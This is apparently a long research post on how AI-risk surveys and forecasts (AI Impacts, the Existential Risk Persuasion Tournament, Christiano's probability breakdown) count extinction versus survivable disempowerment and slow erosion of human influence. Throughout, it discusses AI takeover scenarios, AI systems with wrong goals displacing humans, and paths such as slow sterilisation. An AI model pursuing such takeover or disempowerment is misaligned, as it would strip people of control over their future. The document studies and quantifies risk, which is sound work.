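The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. A smaller survey in 2022 used the two wordings without a time limit, and the medians were the same.

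Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it should be no more likely than all of the ways combined. Yet the mean estimate for losing control was 3.2 points higher than the mean for all of them, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in groups this large. Respondents probably gave a higher number because the question named a cause, which brought a particular story to mind. That a few words made this much difference is a reason not to read much into the exact totals.

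The 1.8-point gap between the answers with and without the time limit could well be due to chance. Taken at face value, the answers place 89% of the mean risk within the next century. Respondents may have expected any AI catastrophe to happen fairly soon, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. Neither explanation rules out slow erosion, since a century is long enough for most of the slow scenarios people have described.

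The word "similarly" could matter more, because someone who imagines a prosperous population with no say in its future may not consider that as severe as extinction, and so may give it no probability here. The researchers' total may therefore leave out part of what potential-based counting includes, and a low excluded share calculated from it would not mean that respondents thought comfortable disempowerment unlikely. The summit question asked only for "permanent" disempowerment, without comparing it to extinction.

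Another question in the same survey asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These categories rank results from good to bad, so they do not separate the outcomes. The worst category had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because this median was close to those in the table, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or comparable disempowerment.

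The means are further apart, at 9% and 16.2%. The question format could explain the whole gap, because people may give the worst outcome a lower number when they have to divide 100 points among five outcomes. Some of the gap could also be disempowerment that respondents considered only "on balance bad".

Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the team chose the broader wording to include anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. She says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written answers, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. This is weak evidence, because a person can worry more about one outcome and still think another more probable.

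Ratings of particular scenarios offer a more direct view of slow erosion. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven AI-related developments deserved over the next thirty years. Manipulation of public opinion drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 79%, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations from 73%. Both could be part of a slow loss of influence. But when the scenarios were ranked by the share of "extreme" ratings, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, and powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions came tenth. The ratings combine how likely something is with how bad it would be, so they cannot be turned into shares of the risk. They do suggest that AI researchers were less concerned about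 the central scenario of slow disempowerment than about some developments that could contribute to it.

The 5% median does not seem to depend on a minority of worried people. According to AI Impacts, participants who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. The much higher median at the summit probably has more to do with who attended than with the slightly different question. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are plainly not typical of AI researchers. When the organisers of one such public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts wording for their audience, the mean before the event was 50.5% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

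AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024. In late 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but none seem to have appeared since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People could hold that policy preference whether they fear extinction or a comfortable loss of control.

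### Asking about lost value

In a May 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used potential-based counting. He asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". He avoided the term "existential risk" because people sometimes confuse it with extinction.

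Forty-four people estimated the probability of the loss from each of two causes. For too little technical research on AI safety, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

The broad definition greatly affected some answers. One respondent gave 50% for AI systems not doing what people wanted, explaining that a nearly ideal future might require advanced AI that works as intended. The 50% therefore included futures in which nobody builds such AI. Under the narrow reading this person considered most plausible, the answer was about 15%, which is 70% lower even without restricting the question to extinction. Another respondent, who gave 20% to both questions, was unsure whether to include a future far better than the present but not as good as it could have been, and chose a number between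 the answers the two readings would give.

Readers also asked how much value had to disappear before the loss was drastic. Bensinger thought that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would qualify. One reader pointed out that Ord requires most of humanity's potential to be gone, with very little left. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because many accounts of AI catastrophe involve losing more than 98% of the future's value, where the exact number hardly matters. It would matter for slow erosion, because if people lived well under AI control and the future kept half its possible value, Bensinger would count the loss but Ord apparently would not.

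The question about what deployers wanted can miss slow erosion altogether. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each company's AI may do exactly what the company intends while people as a whole lose influence. One respondent noted that deployers' aims may conflict with the value of the future, and said that reading the question literally would lower the answer from 56% to 38%.

The results also depended on who answered. Of the 27 people who named their employer, five worked at MIRI, and their mean for the deployment question was 80%, compared with 28% among respondents who named other employers. Bensinger's medians were also well above the 10% in the 2020 scenario survey, even though that survey included misuse. These differences are too large for readers to attribute the gap between Bensinger's totals and the merged ones to a broader definition.

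### Asking for the biggest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise the AI Impacts question for a different reason. They argue that asking experts for a probability of catastrophe hides the experts' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas about risk. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and let them answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

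Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk and 1.0% under disempowerment, a separate category. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Other categories that could involve a slow loss of influence included alignment and control (4.0%), the concentration of power (3.9%) and a lack of human oversight in decisions (1.9%).

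Dividing 1.0 by the 4.4 points for existential risk and disempowerment together gives 23%, but this is not an excluded share, because the percentages measure how many people named each concern as their greatest worry. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The categories also do not match the definitions. "Existential risk" covers catastrophic or irreversible harm, and a rogue AI takeover and human extinction appear in the same example. "Disempowerment" includes the loss of meaning that automation might cause. The answers do show that few researchers in 2024 spontaneously named either outcome as their main concern.

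AI Impacts considers its own survey more reliable than the London survey, partly because 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey because they count everyone who started it, while the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the people contacted. Both figures are lower than 15%, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

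### How the totals reached the public

Some of the confusion began with the researchers. The 2024 version of the AI Impacts paper describes the merged answers as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and the journal version reports them under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" Grace has since warned that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because people may associate extinction and disempowerment with different causes.

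Other writers have simplified it in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, reports the 14.4% as an average "extinction risk within 100 years", although it soon adds that definitions of doom vary. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article critical of the survey, reported both halves of the question correctly.

In September 2026 p(doom) became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's estimate was specifically about extinction, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported it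 accurately.

News coverage can mix extinction estimates with broader ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* opens with researchers calculating the risk of human extinction, then cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could also cover a collapse, a dictatorship or a permanent loss of control. A reader who takes the 25% as another extinction estimate unknowingly assumes that none of it covers outcomes that humanity survives.

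*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) similarly refers to extinction in its title but quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios, Christiano also wrote that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence. He was treating deaths as a possible result of losing control, and he wrote of most people, not all.

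Critics of p(doom) sometimes narrowed its meaning too. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argued that the numbers are not based on data, but defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. It also said that Hubinger's estimate ran to 2030, although "within the next decade" would mean 2036.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was more careful in one respect, because it explained that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It then listed estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Amodei's estimate was for a "catastrophic outcome" and the other two were undefined, so readers could not tell how much of any estimate was a chance of dying.

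## Forecasting studies that count deaths and collapse

Forecasting researchers have asked mostly about deaths, population and economic output, because forecasts of these will be easier to check in 2100 than forecasts of disempowerment. Their questions are clearer than the merged ones in the AI Impacts and summit surveys, but the answers don't capture a slow loss of influence in which few people die.

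### The 2022 tournament

The largest of these studies is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and 80 experts, about 30 of whom answered as AI specialists. They made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release.

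The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and they were scored on how close those predictions came. The Institute also awarded prizes for well-argued explanations. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts many decades ahead.

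In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly looser than requiring that nobody survives. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
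| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, about six and eight times the superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups differed much less about how likely a catastrophe was to cause extinction. Counting only extinction removes 82% of the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe and 75% of the experts'. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, so counting only extinction removes 98%. They considered an AI catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one, but much more likely to kill almost everyone.

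Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower forecasts, especially for extinction. In the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction. In the top fifth of experts, only five people, they were 3% and 0.24%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Their high scores may therefore be weak evidence that they can predict the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on the 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025.

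### What a death count leaves out

In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, everyone might be alive and richer than today in 2100, even though AI systems pursuing the wrong goals ran the economy and the state. A forecaster certain of this future should have answered 0% to both of the tournament's AI questions, and so should a forecaster certain that people would stay in charge.

Some of the participants' reasons for low forecasts have no bearing on whether people keep control. Several teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. One team thought that AI systems interested in human affairs would probably want to control people rather than destroy them, because people could be useful. That is a good reason to lower a forecast of mass death, but permanent control by AI could itself be the catastrophe under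 potential-based counting.

One reader of the results supposed that the participants' probability of existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, would fall between their figures for extinction and catastrophe. This would be true if AI systems could take control only by killing a large part of humanity. If they could take control without mass death, the probability could be higher than both figures.

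The five-year limit also excludes some slow deaths. If births stopped and 9% of the remaining people died in every five-year period, the population would shrink by about three quarters by 2100 without meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Extinction by 2100 would require much faster losses. At just under 10% every five years, a population of eight billion would take almost 700 years to fall below 5,000. Anyone who forecast extinction by 2100 was therefore also forecasting mass death within some five-year period, and the tournament had no question about a decline that would end in extinction centuries later.

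### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The tournament had not brought the two sides much closer together, so the Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%.

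Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million years. This is a very strict standard for collapse. One sceptic calculated that the GDP threshold meant an economic decline of over 99% and implied the deaths of at least 85% of people. The organisers had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but could not find a satisfactory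 test for an unrecoverable dystopia.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

A lower forecast didn't always mean less worry about losing control. The most pessimistic participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, at least at first. For example, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep people alive to trade with distant aliens. This participant tentatively put a takeover without extinction at 10%, the same amount by which the forecast had fallen, so the total might not have changed under potential-based counting.

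One reader of the report thought its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. In one of their examples, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually acquire most of the world's wealth and power, while people keep their lives and much of their property. World GDP would grow rapidly and the population need not fall, so this slow path would not count as a catastrophe under the report's definition.

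The definition probably also affected which early signs the participants considered important. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about AI alignment, and the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Neither group learned much from questions about AI's near-term economic effects. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence partly because the economy stops needing their work, so economic changes would be among the earliest signs. But someone forecasting extinction or a million-year collapse may reasonably pay little attention to those changes.

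As a check on their results, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned. The sceptics' answer was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups remained large, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

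The causal test in this question was broad, since a disaster counted if it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A sceptic with the alias Blake gave 1.5%, explaining that, apart from an asteroid strike, it was hard to think of a disaster on this scale in which AI would not play a major part by then. Blake also wondered why an AI that could live practically forever would hurry to kill people when it could slowly sterilise them. Slow sterilisation could cause extinction without ever killing 60% of people within five years.

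### Adding misery to the count

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers added a survey on a wider range of outcomes. It asked about "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They measured well-being by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report, where people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

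| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
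| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI effects that people did not intend | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

In the four well-being rows, the human population stays above half its 2023 level. Forecasters assigned the remaining probability to futures in which nobody develops powerful AI or few people use it, and to "other".

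The concerned and the sceptics then gave their probabilities that at least one of the six harmful outcomes at the top of the table would occur within the next 1,000 years. The medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, much closer than their answers on existential catastrophe (20% and 0.12%). The apparent excluded share is therefore 50% for the concerned (1 − 20/40) and 99.6% for the sceptics (1 − 0.12/30).

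These shares reflect a difference in dates as well as definitions, because the narrow forecasts end in 2100 and the broad ones in 3023. An extinction in 2300 would meet the narrow definition, but the calculation counts it as excluded because it happens after 2100. If the sceptics had put extinction or permanent collapse by 3023 at 10%, for example, their excluded share over the full period would have been 67%.

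Many of them may well have expected more extinction risk after 2100. Following the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. Their median was 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200, while the experts' barely rose, from 6% to 7%. In the 2023 survey, the sceptics likewise gave the six harmful outcomes 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1%. (The sceptics' three medians add up to more than 30% because medians need not add up.)

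The figures for 2100 allow a fairer comparison because the broad and narrow forecasts both end in that year. Narrowing the definition alone excludes 43% of the concerned group's forecast risk (1 − 20/35) and 98% of the sceptics' (1 − 0.12/7.6). The longer period therefore accounts for only a small part of the excluded shares calculated above.

The sceptics' medians for the six harms add up to about 7.6%, of which 6.5 points come from low well-being while most people are still alive. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, of which 15.5 points come from extinction and only 3 from low well-being. Counting only extinction would exclude about 99% of the sceptics' sum and 34% of the concerned group's. The concerned group's figure is less reliable, because its participants gave 35% when asked about all six harms together. None of these shares is precise, because each group had 11 people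 and some answers were missing.

The row on unintended low well-being covers slow erosion most clearly. The organisers' examples for it included misalignment, side effects of AI decisions and "other decentralized effects on society". The sceptics gave this outcome 2.5% and the concerned gave it 1%. But the row counts slow erosion only if life becomes miserable. A population that lost all influence and still rated its life at 5 would belong in the row for well-being between 4 and 8, and a very happy one in the row above 8. The concerned gave those two rows a combined 48% and the sceptics 39%, and any part of this could be comfortable disempowerment. The excluded shares from this survey therefore measure only how much of the risk is misery or mass death short of extinction. They would probably be higher if the total also included a comfortable loss of control.

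### When AI would displace humans

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about control separately. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and that the gap in power between AI and people was at least as wide as the one between people and other species in 2023. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which suggests that they thought displacement had less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

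The two groups differ by 405 years even though both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need much better physical abilities to gain power over resources. They gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop powerful AI but few would use it, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

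80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, written after an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, one of the study's organisers, describes the sceptics as expecting gradual change and the concerned as expecting more abrupt shifts. Several sceptics thought AI would remain a tool, or that human institutions and other AI systems would keep it under adequate control. Others thought people and AI might gradually merge, making it unclear whether either had displaced the other. Expecting gradual change therefore did not necessarily mean expecting slow erosion. One sceptic did worry about a period in which AI systems exerted more and more control over people without yet being clearly superior, because this might lead to conflict. In this scenario, a gradual loss of influence raises the risk of a sudden catastrophe. This worry was part of the reason the sceptic's forecast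 rose from 0.4% to 1.1%.

The displacement dates allow a rough estimate of the concerned group's excluded share if loss of control counts as a catastrophe. The median date of 2045 suggests that a typical member gave displacement at least a 50% chance by then, while the group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. If every displacement were a catastrophe, the total would be at least 50% and the excluded share at least 60% (1 − 20/50). Starting from a total of exactly 50%, counting only half of the 30 points outside extinction and collapse as bad would lower the total to 35% and the excluded share to 43%. These estimates combine medians from two questions, so they show only how much the result depends on whether displacement is bad.

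Participants disagreed about whether displacement would necessarily be a negative outcome. The question covers both people choosing to leave most decisions to AI advisers they trust and AI taking those decisions against their will. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The dates also don't separate slow erosion from sudden takeover, since AI could displace people by 2045 through a coup in 2044 or through twenty years of delegation.

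### Turning slow erosion into questions

To forecast slow erosion directly, researchers need events that would happen if people were losing influence but not otherwise. One attempt is the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would consist of concrete questions on which experts and superforecasters could give probabilities. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the index in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that anyone who disagrees with the theory currently has to write a paper or appear on a podcast.

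Duvenaud was not doing much of the work himself, and named "Deger, Jan, some other people" as the people doing it. He presumably meant Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, another of the paper's co-authors and the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. By July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI and threats to US democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment.

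The main difficulty is that most indicators can have opposite meanings. Duvenaud suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases. A sharp fall might mean that people were isolated and living in virtual reality, but it might also mean that public health had improved. Another candidate is whether humans receive more than 10% of GDP. If hybrids of people and AI won the legal right to count as human, that share could stay high while people as they exist today received almost nothing. But the hybrids might also be successors whom people were right to welcome. Duvenaud also compared disempowered people to a turkey that, until the day it is slaughtered, sees each daily meal as evidence that the farmer is on its side.

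*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a similar objection to measures of AI use. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost an important skill, or they might just be getting more done. The post suggests combining usage statistics with other evidence, such as interviews with users. Interviews could show whether users still understand and direct the work. But they would make the index less objective, and forecasters would have to predict how researchers will interpret the answers.

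Metaculus's U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which had 40 questions in July 2026, shows that forecasters can at least break a gradual political decline into smaller questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* covers it because older measures of democracy rely on expert opinion, which may not persuade a sceptic. Disempowerment is probably harder to measure this way. Everyone can see when a government cancels an election, but elections would still look normal if people kept voting while AI systems shaped their opinions and the state no longer needed their work or taxes.

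In another study, run between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding the questions that would reveal most about catastrophic risk from AI. One question that experts considered especially informative was whether AI would cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. They used it as a warning sign of catastrophe, so it does not show how likely they thought a lasting loss of control was. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, stood at 34%, but too few people had traded on it for the number to mean much.

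Duvenaud is also working on a way to forecast without choosing indicators. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, and a few others, he is training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. The researchers can measure the probability such a model assigns to a real newspaper headline from 1940, and adjust their method until its predictions improve. The same method could estimate the probability of headlines from 2035 using a model trained on text up to 2025. A headline or a future leader's encyclopedia entry might describe a loss of influence that no official statistic would record.

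When models are tested on past decades, later knowledge can get into the training text through wrongly dated documents. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because people tend to ask about wars that happened and not about the many that didn't. Asking a model to assign probabilities across all possible headlines avoids this, but then a trivial stylistic detail, such as a president's new nickname, can affect the score more than the event itself does. Duvenaud also expects history to speed up, which would make the future harder to predict than the decades used for testing.

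The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent risk forecasts still measure catastrophe mainly by deaths. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" and "rapid" describe AI progress, not how quickly a catastrophe would unfold. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters argued that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

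The same survey included a question about political decline. Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Without that assumption, experts expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. Forecasters who expected an increase argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Such a shift could be part of a slow loss of influence, since most people in these states would have less say over their future. But a dictator may hold the power they lose, and a country can become democratic again.

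The 2040 deadline may also be too early for the main mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the panel's previous survey, in April and May 2026, members estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert's answer, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was 2050. If that is right, most states will still depend on their citizens' work and taxes in 2040, so the mechanism will have had little time to take effect.

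## Paul Christiano's breakdown and the replies to it

A forecast that counts only deaths and collapse leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control. Christiano has estimated the probability of both kinds of outcome. In April 2023, after people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast, he published probabilities for different bad outcomes of AI. His is the most detailed split any one person has published. Its broad and narrow totals cover nearly the same period, so they can be compared to estimate the share of bad outcomes that a narrow forecast leaves out.

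Christiano began by distinguishing dying from having a bad future, since AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He also distinguished dying now from dying later, since AI could speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a war, kills people soon afterwards. He would not call those deaths "from AI", but he doubted that most people would find the difference comforting.

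### Three overlapping totals

Christiano's first total is a 22% chance of an AI takeover, by which he means a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, however that world comes about. Of that total, 15 percentage points are for takeovers by AI systems that humans build, including anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. The other 7 are for cases where the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover eventually follows.

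The second total is a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. AI takeovers account for 11 of the 20 percentage points. The other 9 cover deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change that follows.

Christiano's third and broadest total is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. It consists of the 22 points for takeover (which already include the 11 for deaths in a takeover), the 9 for mass death without a takeover, and another 15 for other kinds of damage. His examples of other damage are "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. He did not divide the 15 points among them.

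| Future | Probability | Do most people die within ten years of powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most people | 11% | Yes |
| AI takeover that most people survive | 11% | No |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | Yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | No |
| **Total** | **46%** | Yes: 20%; no: 26% |

One reader was struck that humanity going crazy seemed roughly as big a risk as takeover, and thought work on the former might be valuable because so few people were doing any. Another replied that this risk would probably be much harder to influence, since it would come later, when people would already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them.

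The other 54% includes some bad futures. Another reader pointed out that AI might keep a single immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which humanity would get another chance. Such a future would be terrible but not irreversible, so it falls outside the 46%. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also exclude it because they require permanent loss.

### What the 57% measures

Christiano's total falls from 46% to 20% if only futures in which most people die count as catastrophes. This excludes 26 percentage points, or 57% of the total: 11 for takeovers that most people survive and 15 for other damage.

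Those 26 points are not an estimate of slow erosion, because Christiano did not classify outcomes by speed. His definition of takeover covers slow ones as well as sudden ones, and the 15 points of other damage could include sudden events, such as a small group using AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. Slow erosion would make up 33% of the total if it accounted for all the other damage and no takeovers, and 80% if it also accounted for every takeover. The ten-year limit also leaves out any loss of influence that becomes irreversible only later, and much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe might only be starting when powerful AI arrives.

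The 57% is also inexact as the share excluded by counting only extinction. By "most humans die", Christiano meant that more than half of them die, so if some people survive in some of those futures, the probability of extinction is below 20% and the excluded share is above 57%. When he added up the 46%, Christiano himself called the 9 points for mass death without a takeover "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about this, he said he had assumed that mass death and extinction were very similar and thought this was "kind of close to true".

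Another reader noticed a gap with the opposite effect. The 11 points for deaths in a takeover cover only the ten years after powerful AI, but people might survive a takeover at first and die later. If this accounted for another 3 points of the takeover probability, the chance that most people eventually die would be 23% and the excluded share would be 50%. Christiano expected almost all takeovers to happen within those ten years, but he gave no figure for later deaths.

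He also warned that his numbers change from day to day, usually without his having learned anything new. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure. If the total moved to 33% or 66% while the 20% for mass death stayed the same, the excluded share would be 39% or 70%. If all the parts rose and fell together, it would stay at 57%. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that figure.

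The total also depends on how bad losing control would be. Christiano wrote that a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future", but he included all 22 points because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, which he expected to be bad on average. Someone who considered half of the survivable takeovers acceptable would get a total of 40.5% and an excluded share of 51%. When asked why people might survive, Christiano gave several reasons an AI might care about them slightly. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but said it made little difference to his own priorities, because a world run by AI systems that care little about people is bad for people anyway.

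A reader asked Christiano about a tweet that put his p(doom) at 50% and presented that number as the chance of AI killing everyone. He replied that it probably referred to his estimate of irreversible damage. His estimate for most people dying in a takeover was 11%. He added that he generally didn't know what people meant by p(doom). He suspected they assumed that nearly all existential risk from AI comes from loss of control, and that loss of control always ends in extinction. He thought both assumptions were hard to defend.

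### Replies in the same form

Several readers replied with their own numbers, and one reached a similar split from a few deliberately rough guesses. This commenter set aside 33% for futures outside all the categories and gave misuse of AI, for example to make weapons, a 10% chance of being existentially bad. If people either solved alignment before AI could take over the world or failed to do so before it did, the commenter put 60% on the first and 40% on the second. Applied in turn, these guesses give about 7 points to misuse, 24 to takeover and 36 to futures that turn out fine. The commenter's totals were 24% for takeover and 31% for doom.

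This person expected many humans to live reasonably well in about half of the takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15% to 20%. The excluded share is between 35% (1 − 20/31) and 52% (1 − 15/31), and nearly all of it comes from survivable takeovers, at about 12 percentage points. Christiano's excluded share comes mostly from other damage, which this commenter doubted because derailing the world would take "active effort". The commenter agreed with Christiano's reply that extinction would also be fairly hard to cause, but that the world was much less protected against takeovers and other failures because no outside feedback corrects them.

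They may differ less than their totals suggest, because the unclassified third could include some of what Christiano called other damage. If that third split between good and bad futures in the same proportion as the rest, the commenter's total would be 46%, the same as Christiano's. If it were all damage that people survive, the total would be 64% and the excluded share would be 69% to 77%. The commenter thought the similarity to Christiano's numbers mostly reflected how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. That seems right, since a third of the probability had no description.

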